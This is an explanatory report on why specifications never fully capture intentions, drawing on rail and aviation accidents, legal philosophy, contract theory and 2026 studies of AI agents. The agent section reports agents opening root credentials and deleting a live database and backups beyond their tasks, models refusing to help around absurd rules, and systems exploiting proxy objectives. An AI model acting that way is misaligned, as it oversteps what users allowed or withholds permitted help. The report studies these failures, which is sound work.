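# Why no specification captures everything people want from a machine, and when a human must be able to override it

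## What is meant by instruction, specification and override

People control automated machines by setting down what they want in a form the machine can use. A railway company writes requirements for a train door, and a programmer turns requirements into code. A developer trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model, a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than written steps, to score well on some measure. What they set down leaves out some of what they want, and a machine can do harm as a result. This report covers whether more careful work could ever make the description complete and, if not, whether a person must always be able to step in.

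The everyday meanings of these terms overlap, so this report defines them separately. An *intention* is what a person wants to happen, including what they would say they wanted in cases they have not thought of. An *instruction* is an intention put into words. A *specification* is a precise condition against which someone can check a system's behaviour. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition from the international vocabulary for systems and software engineering, in which a specification is a detailed formulation that definitively describes a system so that people can develop or validate it. This report uses the narrower sense because problems tend to start when people have to turn a wish into something checkable.

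From the specification, builders make a program or device, or train a model, and this produces behaviour in the world. Train doors show the whole chain:

| Stage | Train doors |
|---|---|
| Intention | The doors never hurt anyone |
| Instruction | Do not depart with a door obstructed |
| Specification | The doors detect any object above a set thickness, and the motors get no power until every door has closed and locked |
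| Program or device | The door controller, its sensors and the circuit to the motors |
| Behaviour | The train stays or leaves, with real passengers around it |

### A strap in a train door

On 10 April 2015 a passenger stepped off a train at West Wickham, in south London, with a backpack over one shoulder. The doors closed on the backpack, opened slightly, as designed, and closed again on one thin strap. A light in the cab then showed that all doors had closed and locked. Two seconds later a trainee driver applied power. The train dragged the passenger along the platform until she fell through the gap between the platform and the train, suffering life-changing injuries. *Passenger trapped and dragged under a train at West Wickham* (2016), a report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), examines the doors step by step and shows what can be left out at each stage.

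An operator's instruction already leaves out some of what they want. A train operator wants doors that hurt nobody, but also wants trains to leave, since a train that always stands with its doors open is harmless but useless. "Do not depart with a door obstructed" is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't cover other ways of getting hurt. For instance, a closing door can injure someone while the train stands still. When the West Wickham doors shut from a partly open position, RAIB measured a peak force of about 635 newtons, against a present-day limit of 300.

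Next, somebody has to decide how large an object counts as an obstruction. The standard for these doors required them to reopen or push less hard when a 25 mm test object was between the closing edges. For anything thinner, it required only that a person could "easily" pull the object out. This relies on an *environment assumption*, a claim about the world outside the machine that must be true for the specification to work as intended. Here, the claim is that whatever gets caught will behave like the smooth test piece. RAIB tested the passenger's own backpack. A person of her build could pull with about 240 newtons. The strap came out at 90 newtons when it lay flat but needed 280 when twisted, and with a buckle flat against the inside of the doors it held until the buckle broke at 516. The assumption was therefore true of a flat strap but not a twisted one. No British standard, then or at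 the time of the report, required doors to detect anything so thin.

Newer doors have the same difficulty with objects of a different size. Under the European standard described in RAIB's *Passenger trapped and dragged at Ealing Broadway* (2026), doors must detect a bar 30 mm by 60 mm but must not detect one 10 mm by 50 mm, so they close on the smaller bar and the train can leave. The second requirement reflects that people also want trains to depart, and doors that reopened for every coat hem would presumably keep them in stations. A small adult's finger is about 18 mm thick, which falls between the thicknesses of the two bars. On 24 November 2024, at Ealing Broadway in west London, doors that met the standard closed on a passenger's hand without detecting it, and the train dragged the passenger about 12 metres.

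Road rules have the same problem. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite the British Highway Code, under which an overtaking driver should move back to the left as soon as possible but "not cut in". A human driver can follow this rule as written, but a programmer has to decide how many metres count as cutting in, which the rule does not specify.

Something else is lost or added when a builder turns a specification into a device. The builder settles any point the specification leaves open, knowingly or not. Two manufacturers built trains of the West Wickham type to one specification. On one manufacturer's trains, a passenger could still open a door for a moment after the driver had begun to close them all, and the door would then shut suddenly on whoever was passing through, which is how the backpack got caught. The other manufacturer's trains did not have this problem, because their controls switch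 off the passenger buttons as soon as the driver starts closing the doors. The specification did not require this. As RAIB describes it, the buttons were in fact supposed to stay live until a warning alarm had finished, so on a literal reading the safer trains depart from the specification, though RAIB does not draw that conclusion.

This step is harder to inspect in a trained model, because nobody writes out the conditions on which the model acts. Developers choose examples and a score, and training adjusts the model until the score is high. The score is a *proxy objective*, a measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of what people want. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of systems for detecting COVID-19 in X-ray images, which can reach high accuracy by exploiting irrelevant features of the data instead of identifying the disease.

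Finally, the world changes. RAIB's *Managing risk at the platform-train interface* (2026) cites industry research in which 58% of passengers wrongly believed that train doors reopen like lift doors. The West Wickham passenger believed something similar, which is partly why she tugged at the strap instead of slipping out of it. At Ealing Broadway, the platform changed in 2020, when a new waiting room was built at least 0.7 metres closer to the edge than the old one. This squeezed the crowd into a bottleneck beside the doors and may have hidden them from the driver's cameras. RAIB could find no new assessment of the cameras after the waiting room was built.

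### Verification and validation

*Verification* is checking that a system meets its specification, and *validation* is checking that the specification matches the intention. In 1984 the engineer Barry Boehm summarized verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", as quoted in *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. NASA's systems engineering guidance also treats product verification as proof that an end product conforms to its requirements. Usage varies somewhat, and Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) apply both words to the requirements as well as to the product. For them, validating a product means having representative operators use it in a representative environment to see whether it meets the customer's needs.

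Passing verification is no evidence of passing validation, because verification compares the system only with its specification. The result would be the same whatever the intention behind the specification had been. If a specification requires doors to react to a 25 mm object, they will pass or fail that test whether the operator cares about straps, cares only about suitcases, or has never thought about either.

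Three accidents show this. At West Wickham, the doors passed the 25 mm test after the accident, and the doors at Ealing Broadway complied with their standard. RAIB reports that doors closed on a passenger's arm at Bushey, north-west of London, in 2018, and that they reopened as required when the maintainer later tested them with an object of the defined dimensions. An engineer who looked only at the test results would have found nothing to correct in the obstacle detection in any of these cases.

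A system can also breach its specification and serve people better as a result, as the trains with the early button cut-off may have done. Verification still matters because a good specification protects nobody if the doors do not meet it, and verification shows whether they do.

Validation is the harder job because there is no complete document to compare the specification with. Part of what people intend is how they would answer questions that nobody has yet had reason to ask. A railway manager in 1990 may never have thought about twisted straps, but it is obvious what the manager would have said if asked. Engineers can look for such cases, as RAIB did when it tested the real backpack after the injury. A document from the rail regulator ORR contains a recommendation that London Underground do this in advance, by assessing how valid its reliance is on door detection and on drivers noticing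 trapped passengers.

NASA warns engineers not to rely on a product's original verification and validation when they reuse the product in a different system. Yet, as Abeywickrama and colleagues observe, most conventional methods for defining requirements assume that people can state them completely and precisely before a system goes into operation.

### Stop, takeover and veto

An *override* is any act that replaces what an automated system is doing or has decided. There are three kinds, and each requires something different from the person performing it.

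A **stop** ends the operation. An *emergency stop* is an override that does only this and is triggered by a single human action. On British main-line platforms, staff give the emergency stop signal by raising both hands above their head, which works only if the driver sees it. At Ealing Broadway, the employee waved one hand, the driver did not notice, and the employee gave up signalling and helped to pull the passenger free. The driver braked about eight seconds after setting off, having seen someone else running alongside and waving.

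In a **takeover**, a person takes control of a task while it continues. Elizabeth line trains drive themselves through central London, and the driver takes the controls further west. That change is not an override, because it is scheduled and not a response to anything the automatic system has done. A driver who took the controls because the train was braking too late would be overriding the system, and would then have to keep driving, which takes more skill than pressing a button.

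A **veto** blocks a decision before it takes effect. The cab light is in effect the machine's clearance to depart, but the railway Rule Book forbids drivers to rely on it alone. They must look at the monitors, make sure nobody is trapped and start only if it is safe. A driver who sees a hand in the door and leaves the power off has vetoed the departure. This veto can be weak in practice. RAIB has found staff who took the light as confirmation that nothing was trapped and then only glanced at the doors.

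The effect of stopping a system depends on whether it has a *safe state*, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. A train is normally in a safe state at a platform but not in a tunnel full of smoke, and an aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands. Under BSI's *Railway applications. Passenger alarm system. System requirements for mainline rail*, the passenger alarm therefore informs the driver, who may keep the train moving or stop it at a safe location. The train stops automatically only at a platform, or if the driver does not acknowledge the alarm.

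A system is *fail-safe* if a fault, such as a cut wire, brings it to its safe state. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them. The door circuit has to be complete before the motors can draw power, so a broken wire keeps the train in the station. Fail-safe design guards against parts that stop working as specified, so it did not help at West Wickham, where the parts were working normally but did not detect the strap.

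Overrides also have drawbacks. A *false alarm* is an override of a system that was acting correctly. According to SNCF's *Train alarm system*, when a passenger pulls the alarm on a French train, the trains behind must stop too, and traffic halts for at least ten minutes whatever the reason for the alarm.

### Two claims and a missing step

People who argue for human control of machines often fail to separate the claim that nobody can fully close the gap between intention and specification from the claim that this gap makes a human override necessary.

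Train doors lend the claim about the gap some support, but less than the list of accidents suggests, because railways can narrow this particular gap. Some London Underground trains have sensitive door edges that detect thin objects and are meant to stop the train from starting. RAIB reports that the company building the Elizabeth line considered an active system against dragging for its trains, but left it out over worries that the technology was immature and would make the fleet less reliable. The company judged cameras, and platform doors in the central section, to be enough. What happened at Ealing Broadway was therefore partly the result of a choice, not just of a limit on what anyone could specify. However, the Bushey doors already had sensitive edges, and the cab light still came on with an arm between them, so the edges had narrowed the gap without closing it. No number of accidents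 can settle whether some gap must always remain, so that question has to be decided by argument.

The claim about overrides follows less directly from the first claim than the word "therefore" implies. If the specification is incomplete, the machine may at some point do the wrong thing, but a person will not necessarily do better at that moment, or leave the machine alone when it is right. At West Wickham, the human override was a trainee driver and an instructor, both in the cab. The passenger was visible on two of the five monitor screens, and about nine seconds passed between her first step out of the door and the train's first movement, but neither driver saw her. Their duty to check was itself an instruction in words, open to the same losses as any other. Showing that an override is necessary also requires premises about what the person can see, how much time there is, how often the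 person is wrong and whether a safe state is within reach.

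## Why rules written in words do not settle every case

A train driver told to make sure nobody is trapped has to decide what counts as trapped and how hard to look. Philosophers and lawyers argued about such instructions long before train doors were automated. In Book 5 of *The Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle observed that lawmakers have to write in general terms, although on some subjects no general statement is right in every case. His remedy is *equity*, which corrects the law where its generality makes it go wrong. The judge should consider the lawmaker's intention as well as the wording, and supply "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present".

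Aristotle gives an example in the *Rhetoric*. An exact law against wounding with iron would have to list the sizes and kinds of iron that count, and a lifetime would be too short to finish the list. The lawmaker therefore just writes "iron", so a man who hits someone while wearing a ring has broken the law as written, though he is innocent in equity.

Where no general law works, Aristotle recommends a decree made for the occasion, which he compares to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the outline of each stone. The comparison also shows a drawback, since a ruler that bends to fit every stone cannot be used to check whether a stone is straight. Another weakness of equity is that it assumes the lawmaker would have given one definite answer, when an assembly of several hundred people may have had several, or none.

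### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a *penumbra*, where it is unclear whether the word applies. A judge can decide core cases from the wording, but logic alone cannot settle a case in the penumbra, so the judge has to choose in light of what the rule is for.

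Adding definitions to a rule changes which cases are unclear, but some always remain. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), which applies Hart's ideas to AI, points out that legal codes could expand forever, as definitions and exceptions need further definitions and exceptions. It also mentions that bees are sometimes legally fish: in 2022 a California court held that the state could protect bumblebees under its endangered species law because the state's legal definition of "fish" includes invertebrates.

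Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, thought Hart had conceded too little. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) imagined residents who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Others think it is an eyesore and cite the rule against vehicles. A truck is as standard a vehicle as a car, yet Fuller held that nobody can tell whether the rule excludes this one without asking what the rule is for. As Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller was attacking the idea that language alone fixes a rule's core, and would have had little quarrel with the idea that its edge is doubtful.

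Fuller's second example is a rule against sleeping in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning nods off sitting upright. Another man has settled on a bench with a blanket and pillow but has not fallen asleep yet. Only the passenger has broken the rule as worded, but almost anyone would say it was aimed at the other man.

Hart's defenders can reply that the memorial truck does fall under the rule, and that the rule gives a bad result in this case, which is Aristotle's position. The two sides then disagree about whether the error lies in what the rule means or in what it requires. The answer matters little to someone writing instructions, because on both accounts the words alone produce a result their author would reject.

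Hart's side has the stronger argument about practical consequences. If words had no standard instances that held across contexts, people could not rely on rules at all, and a park keeper who may ask of every car whether it defeats the rule's purpose has a great deal of power. Ordinary people seem to consider both a rule's text and its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which the two conflicted, as when a visitor wears brand-new shoes where shoes are banned. Both affected people's judgements of whether the visitor had broken the rule.

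### The pupil who adds two

Hart took it for granted that some applications of a word are beyond doubt. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in sections 185 to 201 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), asked what puts them beyond doubt. In his example, a teacher trains a pupil to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and checks his work on numbers up to 1000. After 1000, the pupil writes 1004, 1008. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way. He has taken the order "add 2" to mean "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000, and so on".

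Nothing the teacher showed him rules this out. The formula 2*n* gives the intended series, but a formula that gives 2*n* up to the 500th term and 1000 + 4(*n* − 500) after it also fits every example the pupil has seen. Any finite list of examples fits infinitely many formulas. The teacher can add an explanation, but the pupil may take that in an unexpected way too, and the same is true of any further explanation. In section 201 Wittgenstein states the resulting paradox that no rule could determine a course of action, because any course of action agrees with the rule under some interpretation.

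Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), turned this into a sceptical argument about meaning. In his example, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 answers 125 to "68 + 57". A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. The right answer would then be 5. The person's past answers fit both operations. An instruction they once gave themselves, such as "count the two heaps together", does not settle which one they meant, since the sceptic can reinterpret "count". Their dispositions do not settle it either, because these show only how the person will answer, mistakes included, and not how the rule says they should.

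Kripke also considered whether a machine could settle the matter by embodying the rule for addition. He thought it could not, because a real machine is finite and can break down, and whether an output counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer meant the machine to do. Engineers rely on the same point whenever they verify a device, since it can malfunction only relative to a description of what it is meant to do.

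In Kripke's own solution, no fact about an isolated individual makes it true that they meant "plus". Instead, a community treats someone as meaning it when their answers agree with everyone else's often enough. Critics including Gordon Baker, Peter Hacker and John McDowell reply that this misreads Wittgenstein, who goes on to call the paradox a misunderstanding in section 201. The paradox arises only if following a rule always means interpreting it first. Someone who has learned to add 2 writes 1002 after 1000 without choosing between interpretations, as part of a shared practice of teaching, correcting and agreeing.

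Both sides therefore agree that something outside the sentence, either communal agreement or a trained practice, fixes how to apply it. So anyone who writes an instruction depends on its recipient having had roughly the right training. Where the practice has never settled a case, as with a twisted strap in a door, neither more examples nor more words are guaranteed to settle it. The argument does not show that instructions usually fail, since nearly everyone writes 1002, and a strange reading that is logically possible may never occur to anybody.

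### Contracts and the right to decide the rest

Businesses face the same difficulty when they write contracts. A *complete contract* would state what each party must do in every possible situation. Real parties do not write one, partly because identifying and describing every contingency takes time and money, and some facts emerge only after signing. Courts cannot enforce a clause that depends on something neither party can prove. A party may also stay silent about a contingency because raising it would weaken its bargaining position.

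In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart asked who should decide when a contract does not cover a decision. They separated the specific rights over an asset that a contract lists from the *residual rights of control*, which cover every other use, and defined ownership as holding the residual rights. In their model, two firms make investments that pay off mainly if they keep working together, when no contract can yet describe the decisions to come. They bargain once the circumstances are clear. The owner can expect a larger share because it is in a stronger position if bargaining fails, and the other firm, foreseeing this, tends to invest too little. If ownership is transferred to that firm, the former owner tends to invest too little instead. Control should therefore go to the firm whose investment matters more, though some loss remains in either case.

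This is a good argument that somebody must have the authority to fill gaps in an incomplete document, but it does not establish that a human must be able to override a machine. Residual control is the right to decide matters the contract does not cover, whereas a veto overrules a decision the machine has already made. Grossman and Hart's firms also have time to negotiate, which a train driver does not.

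Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the economics of incomplete contracts to AI, with a numerical proxy objective, the *reward function*, in place of the contract. They argue that designers routinely cannot specify this function perfectly and should plan for a permanent gap between the score and what people want. Most of the reasons for gaps in contracts have a counterpart in AI. Engineers may be unable to build a reward for some behaviour they care about, just as parties to a contract may be unable to enforce a clause. Parties may also leave gaps because they expect new information, and developers similarly have to decide whether to release a system now or wait until they know more. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison to language models, for which a complete contract would need a correct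 reward for every pair of input and output.

Human contracts differ from machine rewards in how their gaps are filled. Suppose a company pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker walks round it, because custom, law and ordinary decency supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Human contracts can stay short because the parties already share these norms, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way of drawing on them too. People also exploit gaps. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares a badly specified goal to a law with loopholes, since people often work hard to satisfy the letter of a law but not its spirit when they benefit from doing so. How far a machine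 will go in exploiting loopholes depends on what it maximises.

### Language models and incomplete instructions

The vase argument applies well to a robot that has little more than a reward function. A *large language model* is different because it is a program trained on enormous quantities of human writing, including contracts, court judgments and advice columns. If such a model can work out what people mean, a short instruction might achieve what a complete specification could not. This is the most serious objection to everything above, because its proponents accept that words are incomplete but claim that machines now have what the words leave out.

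Judges have begun to consult models about the ordinary meaning of words. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), the American judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that leading models agree with human judgements about legal language to some degree, though they sometimes give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* warns that even when a model answers well, its single confident answer pushes aside the rival readings that the case was about.

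Models can also follow rules too literally. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse to help users get around rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. In one test case, a parent wants to bring a child's motorized wheelchair into a park that bans vehicles.

But answering questions about a rule is easier than acting on an instruction, and several experiments from 2026 test *AI agents*, which are models connected to tools so that their output causes actions. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that agents could already do and deleted one or two pieces of information from each. For one set of 100 altered tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded on the original version of every task at least once in three attempts. It succeeded on 47% with information missing, and on 78% when it could ask a simulated user questions. The drop was so large partly because half of the altered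 tasks selected were ones that agents had always failed in trials. The recovery is more informative because it shows that the model could do the work once it had the missing facts.

How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the model and the task. Gemini 3 Flash never asked on a set of programming problems, while GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of attempts at the tasks just described. The prompt's description of the user also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when the prompt described a user sitting and waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive. Pu and colleagues also note that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" can be worse than deleting it, since an agent may notice a missing detail but make a confident wrong guess about what a vague phrase means.

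*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested separately what happens when different kinds of information are ambiguous or missing from an instruction. Each of 48 fully specified tasks was rewritten in six versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or absent. Five models, each running in four agent programs, produced 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the intended task and kept to the intended constraints, including any the instruction left out.

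| What the instruction lacked | Finished the task | Kept to constraints | Succeeded | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
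| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

The low scores for missing goals look worse than they are because nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as not having finished. Missing constraints are more worrying. Agents finished as often as with full instructions, but they almost never asked questions and broke the unstated rules nearly every time. The experiment's design explains some of these violations, since agents can't obey a prohibition they have no way to guess, but some of the prohibitions were guessable. When asked to create a storage bucket, for example, agents without the constraint opened a packet of root credentials, which give full access to the account. An employee given the same request would probably have left them alone.

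Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna had the two highest success rates when the instructions were complete and the two lowest when something was missing from them.

Mistakes matter more when an agent can delete things. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, cite an incident that year in which an agent reportedly working on a test system at the company PocketOS deleted the live database and its backups. To study such errors, they built 69 maintenance tasks, such as removing old software branches, and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents ran without asking permission, and a program compared the system's state before and after.

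Across five combinations of model and agent software, agents touched the wrong object or went further than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. Vague targets reduced accuracy most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of actions were correct and went no further than needed, compared with 8.6% when it used a phrase that fitted several candidates. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). They asked for clarification in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs. These were mostly small models, and only one action per task counted as safe, so the exact rates will not transfer to other systems. Still, the possible damage made little difference in any combination, whereas a person told to delete "the old one" would surely hesitate more over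 a live system than over a test copy.

A wrong guess is harder to spot when the output is a report. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, gave incomplete research questions to three agents that search the web and write long answers with references. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Their answers met the original need less well, but in the two agents whose references could be checked, the sources supported the claims about as well as they did for complete questions. A reader could therefore check every reference and still not notice that the report answered a somewhat different question.

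Failure to recognise an unclear request does not seem to be the whole cause. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often identify a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, yet rarely ask for clarification by default. Telling them to ask more is not enough. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models guided only by a prompt either questioned every request or asked things too vague to help. Training works better. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026), which learned when a question was worth asking, sought clarification for 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test set and judged correctly whether to ask for 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear.

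So the objection is right that a machine can bring some understanding of its own to an instruction, and the gap between instruction and intention is smaller for a language model than for the robot with the boxes. But asking a question helps only when the agent has some sign that something is missing and the user can supply it. When a prohibition is unstated, the agent often has no such sign, which fits the low rate of questions in *AM-Bench*. Fuller's residents, who were quarrelling over the truck, couldn't give the agent an answer until they settled what the park is for.

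## How software can meet its specification and still cause an accident

Even when everyone agrees on what they want and an engineer states it precisely, a program can meet the specification exactly and still cause an accident. The specification describes the signals a computer sends and receives, while the accident happens in the world around it. In the 1990s, Michael Jackson, a British software engineer, and Pamela Zave of AT&T Bell Laboratories worked out how the signals and the world have to be connected.

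### The turnstile at the zoo

Jackson and Zave start from the *requirement*, a condition in the world that a customer wants a machine to bring about. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives the example of a zoo that wants nobody to enter without paying. The computer that controls the turnstile can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier, but it has no sensor for a person entering the zoo. The requirement therefore cannot go into the program as it stands.

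Each visitor has to push the turnstile's barrier before entering, and a locked barrier will not move, so the program only has to keep the barrier locked unless there have been more coins than pushes. This rule mentions only events that the computer can detect or cause, so a programmer can implement it without knowing anything about zoos. Jackson and Zave use the word "specification" only for rules of this kind.

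The general form is

W, S ⊢ R

where W is the set of environment assumptions, S the specification and R the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that anyone who accepts W and S can deduce R without knowing anything else about the world. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E, for environment, where others write W, for world.

The deduction can be valid even when W is false. If a visitor climbs over the barrier, someone has entered without paying, yet the program has met S and a programmer searching the code will find no error. When W is false, R may still hold by luck, but the deduction no longer gives a reason to expect it.

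Writing R so that a machine can satisfy it may already give up part of the intention. The zoo also wants anyone who has paid to be able to enter. Jackson and Zave point out that no turnstile can ensure this, since a queue or a police cordon may block the way, so they require only that the machine not prevent entry. Some requirements have no specification at all. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. An ordinary lift cannot tell which passenger pressed which button, so no program could do this without new equipment.

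### Nine seconds at Warsaw

Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 with 70 people on board, landed at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 as a storm front crossed the airport. Besides its wheel brakes, the aircraft could slow down using reverse thrust from the engines and ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. Both are dangerous in flight, so the software kept them locked until sensors indicated that the aircraft had landed. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the exact conditions. The table adds the requirement and the assumptions, which are reconstructed from how the system worked.

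| Label | Statement | On the day |
|---|---|---|
| R | Spoilers and reverse thrust work on the runway when the pilots select them, and never in the air | Failed, with a delay of about nine seconds |
| S | Spoilers extend only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears have compressed, or the wheels on both are turning faster than 72 knots | Met |
| S | Reverse thrust starts only if both shock absorbers have compressed | Met |
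| W | An aircraft on the runway puts enough weight on its wheels to compress both shock absorbers, which takes at least 6,300 kg each | False |
| W | The wheels of an aircraft moving fast along the runway turn faster than 72 knots | Probably false |

Crews landing earlier had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots flew the approach about 20 knots faster than usual. The wind had also shifted behind them, and at touchdown the tailwind was 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot banked slightly to the right to counter the crosswind, and the right wheels touched first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings still carried much of the weight. The left shock absorber did not compress until the aircraft had slowed and reached the 1,525-metre mark, nine seconds after the right wheels touched down.

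The spoilers were fully out two seconds later, and reverse thrust reached full power three seconds after that. The wheel brakes, which needed the wheels to be turning, took about four seconds to begin working. Water on the runway had probably made the tyres slide from the start. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. One of the pilots and a passenger died, and 51 people were seriously injured.

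The specification contained a circular dependency that was harmless on an ordinary landing. Spoilers reduce the wings' lift, but at Warsaw they could not extend until the wings had already lost enough lift for the aircraft's weight to compress the shock absorbers.

Reverse thrust was delayed in this accident because the bank and the excess speed kept the left shock absorber from compressing. Aquaplaning, in which tyres ride on a film of water, can explain why the alternative condition for the spoilers was not met, but reverse thrust did not depend on wheel speed. Writers on requirements often tell a simpler version. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* suggests that the accident may have come from the assumption that an aircraft's wheels turn if and only if it is moving on the runway, which fails during aquaplaning.

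The aircraft had arguably not landed during those nine seconds, since one side was barely resting on the ground, if at all. Whether R failed depends on what "on the runway" means, and this is a borderline case, in what Hart called the penumbra. But the pilots had no doubt that they wanted reverse thrust. Four seconds after the first contact, they moved the reverse levers to full, and the commission found that they had no way to override the lock, even in an emergency.

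If the aircraft had braked from the moment its right wheels touched down, it would have stopped before the end of the runway, according to a rough calculation that uses the commission's average deceleration for the rollout and ignores the weight still on the wings. Even so, the commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and the design of the braking system only as a contributing factor. The pilots had not reacted to a tailwind that their instruments displayed, and they tried to brake when they could still have abandoned the landing.

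Lufthansa's manual was incomplete too. Pilots facing windshear could add up to 20 knots if the runway was long enough, but the manual gave no method for calculating the runway length needed at the higher speed. The commission recommended adding one. It also recommended that Airbus consider letting crews use spoilers and reverse thrust in an emergency, whatever the sensors indicated.

### Looking for false assumptions in advance

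Engineers can look for false assumptions in W before anyone gets hurt. Van Lamsweerde describes a method called *obstacle analysis*, in which engineers suppose that each assumption is false and work backwards to find what could make it so. His example is a car that releases its own handbrake when the driver wants to set off. The computer cannot detect what the driver wants, so it monitors the engine speed, on the assumption that the engine speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. The engineer then asks what else could speed up the engine. Air conditioning could, so on a hot day the car might release its handbrake when nobody intends to move. The designers can exclude that case, or drop the assumption and give the driver a button.

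Analysts applying the same method to the A320 would have begun by asking how an aircraft could be on a runway without compressing both shock absorbers. They would probably have thought of a crosswind landing in which one side touches down first, because such landings are common. It is less clear whether they would have combined this with excess speed, a tailwind, standing water and worn tyres, all of which were present at Warsaw.

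Some assumptions should be checked more carefully than others. A law of physics will not change after the system goes into service, but van Lamsweerde also counts *expectations*, which are assumptions about how people will behave that no machine can enforce. When Boeing's designers built the 737 MAX, they relied on an expectation about how quickly pilots would react. Jackson adds that a new system often changes the surroundings it was designed for, since drivers alter their routes and workers their habits, so W has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running. He also thinks the search for assumptions has no natural end, because any general statement about the world may have an unlimited number of exceptions.

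### What a proof of correctness is about

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, wrote *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) while the United States was considering a computer-controlled defence against nuclear missiles. In it he describes a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when an American early-warning system reported a massive Soviet attack. The radar at Thule, in Greenland, had detected the moon rising. Nobody had thought about the moon when deciding how the system should respond.

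Smith's argument is based on the *model*, meaning the designers' decision about which objects and properties in the world the system will deal with. A warning system's model might contain echoes, positions and speeds. Both the program and its specification use these terms. A proof of correctness therefore compares one description with another, and Smith suggested calling this *relative consistency* instead of correctness. The proof consists of statements and depends on the assumption that they fit the world, so it cannot establish that they do. This limit would remain even if a computer could check every program against its specification, which undecidability results rule out.

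Every model has to leave things out, because a model that included everything would be as unmanageable as the world itself. But an action based on a model also affects the things the model left out. For example, a missile launched because of an echo in a model would hit a real city and everything in it.

The argument is convincing about what proofs can establish, and Jackson's scheme is compatible with it, since somebody has to check the statements in W against the world. But the argument doesn't show how large the danger is. A model of a coin slot may omit nothing that matters. People can also change the world to fit the model. Jackson observes that nobody is unsure whether a key on a keyboard was pressed, because engineers built keyboards to remove that doubt, whereas it can be unclear whether one car hit another. People can be wrong about the world too. The bump of the right wheels gave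 the Warsaw pilots the false impression that both sides had landed, so for a few seconds they were also acting on a wrong description of the aircraft.

### How often the specification is at fault

*Out of Control*, which the UK Health and Safety Executive first published in 1995 and revised in 2003, classified 34 incidents involving industrial control systems by the stage at which the main cause arose. Specification accounted for 44%, changes after commissioning for 21%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for 15%, and installation and commissioning for 6%.

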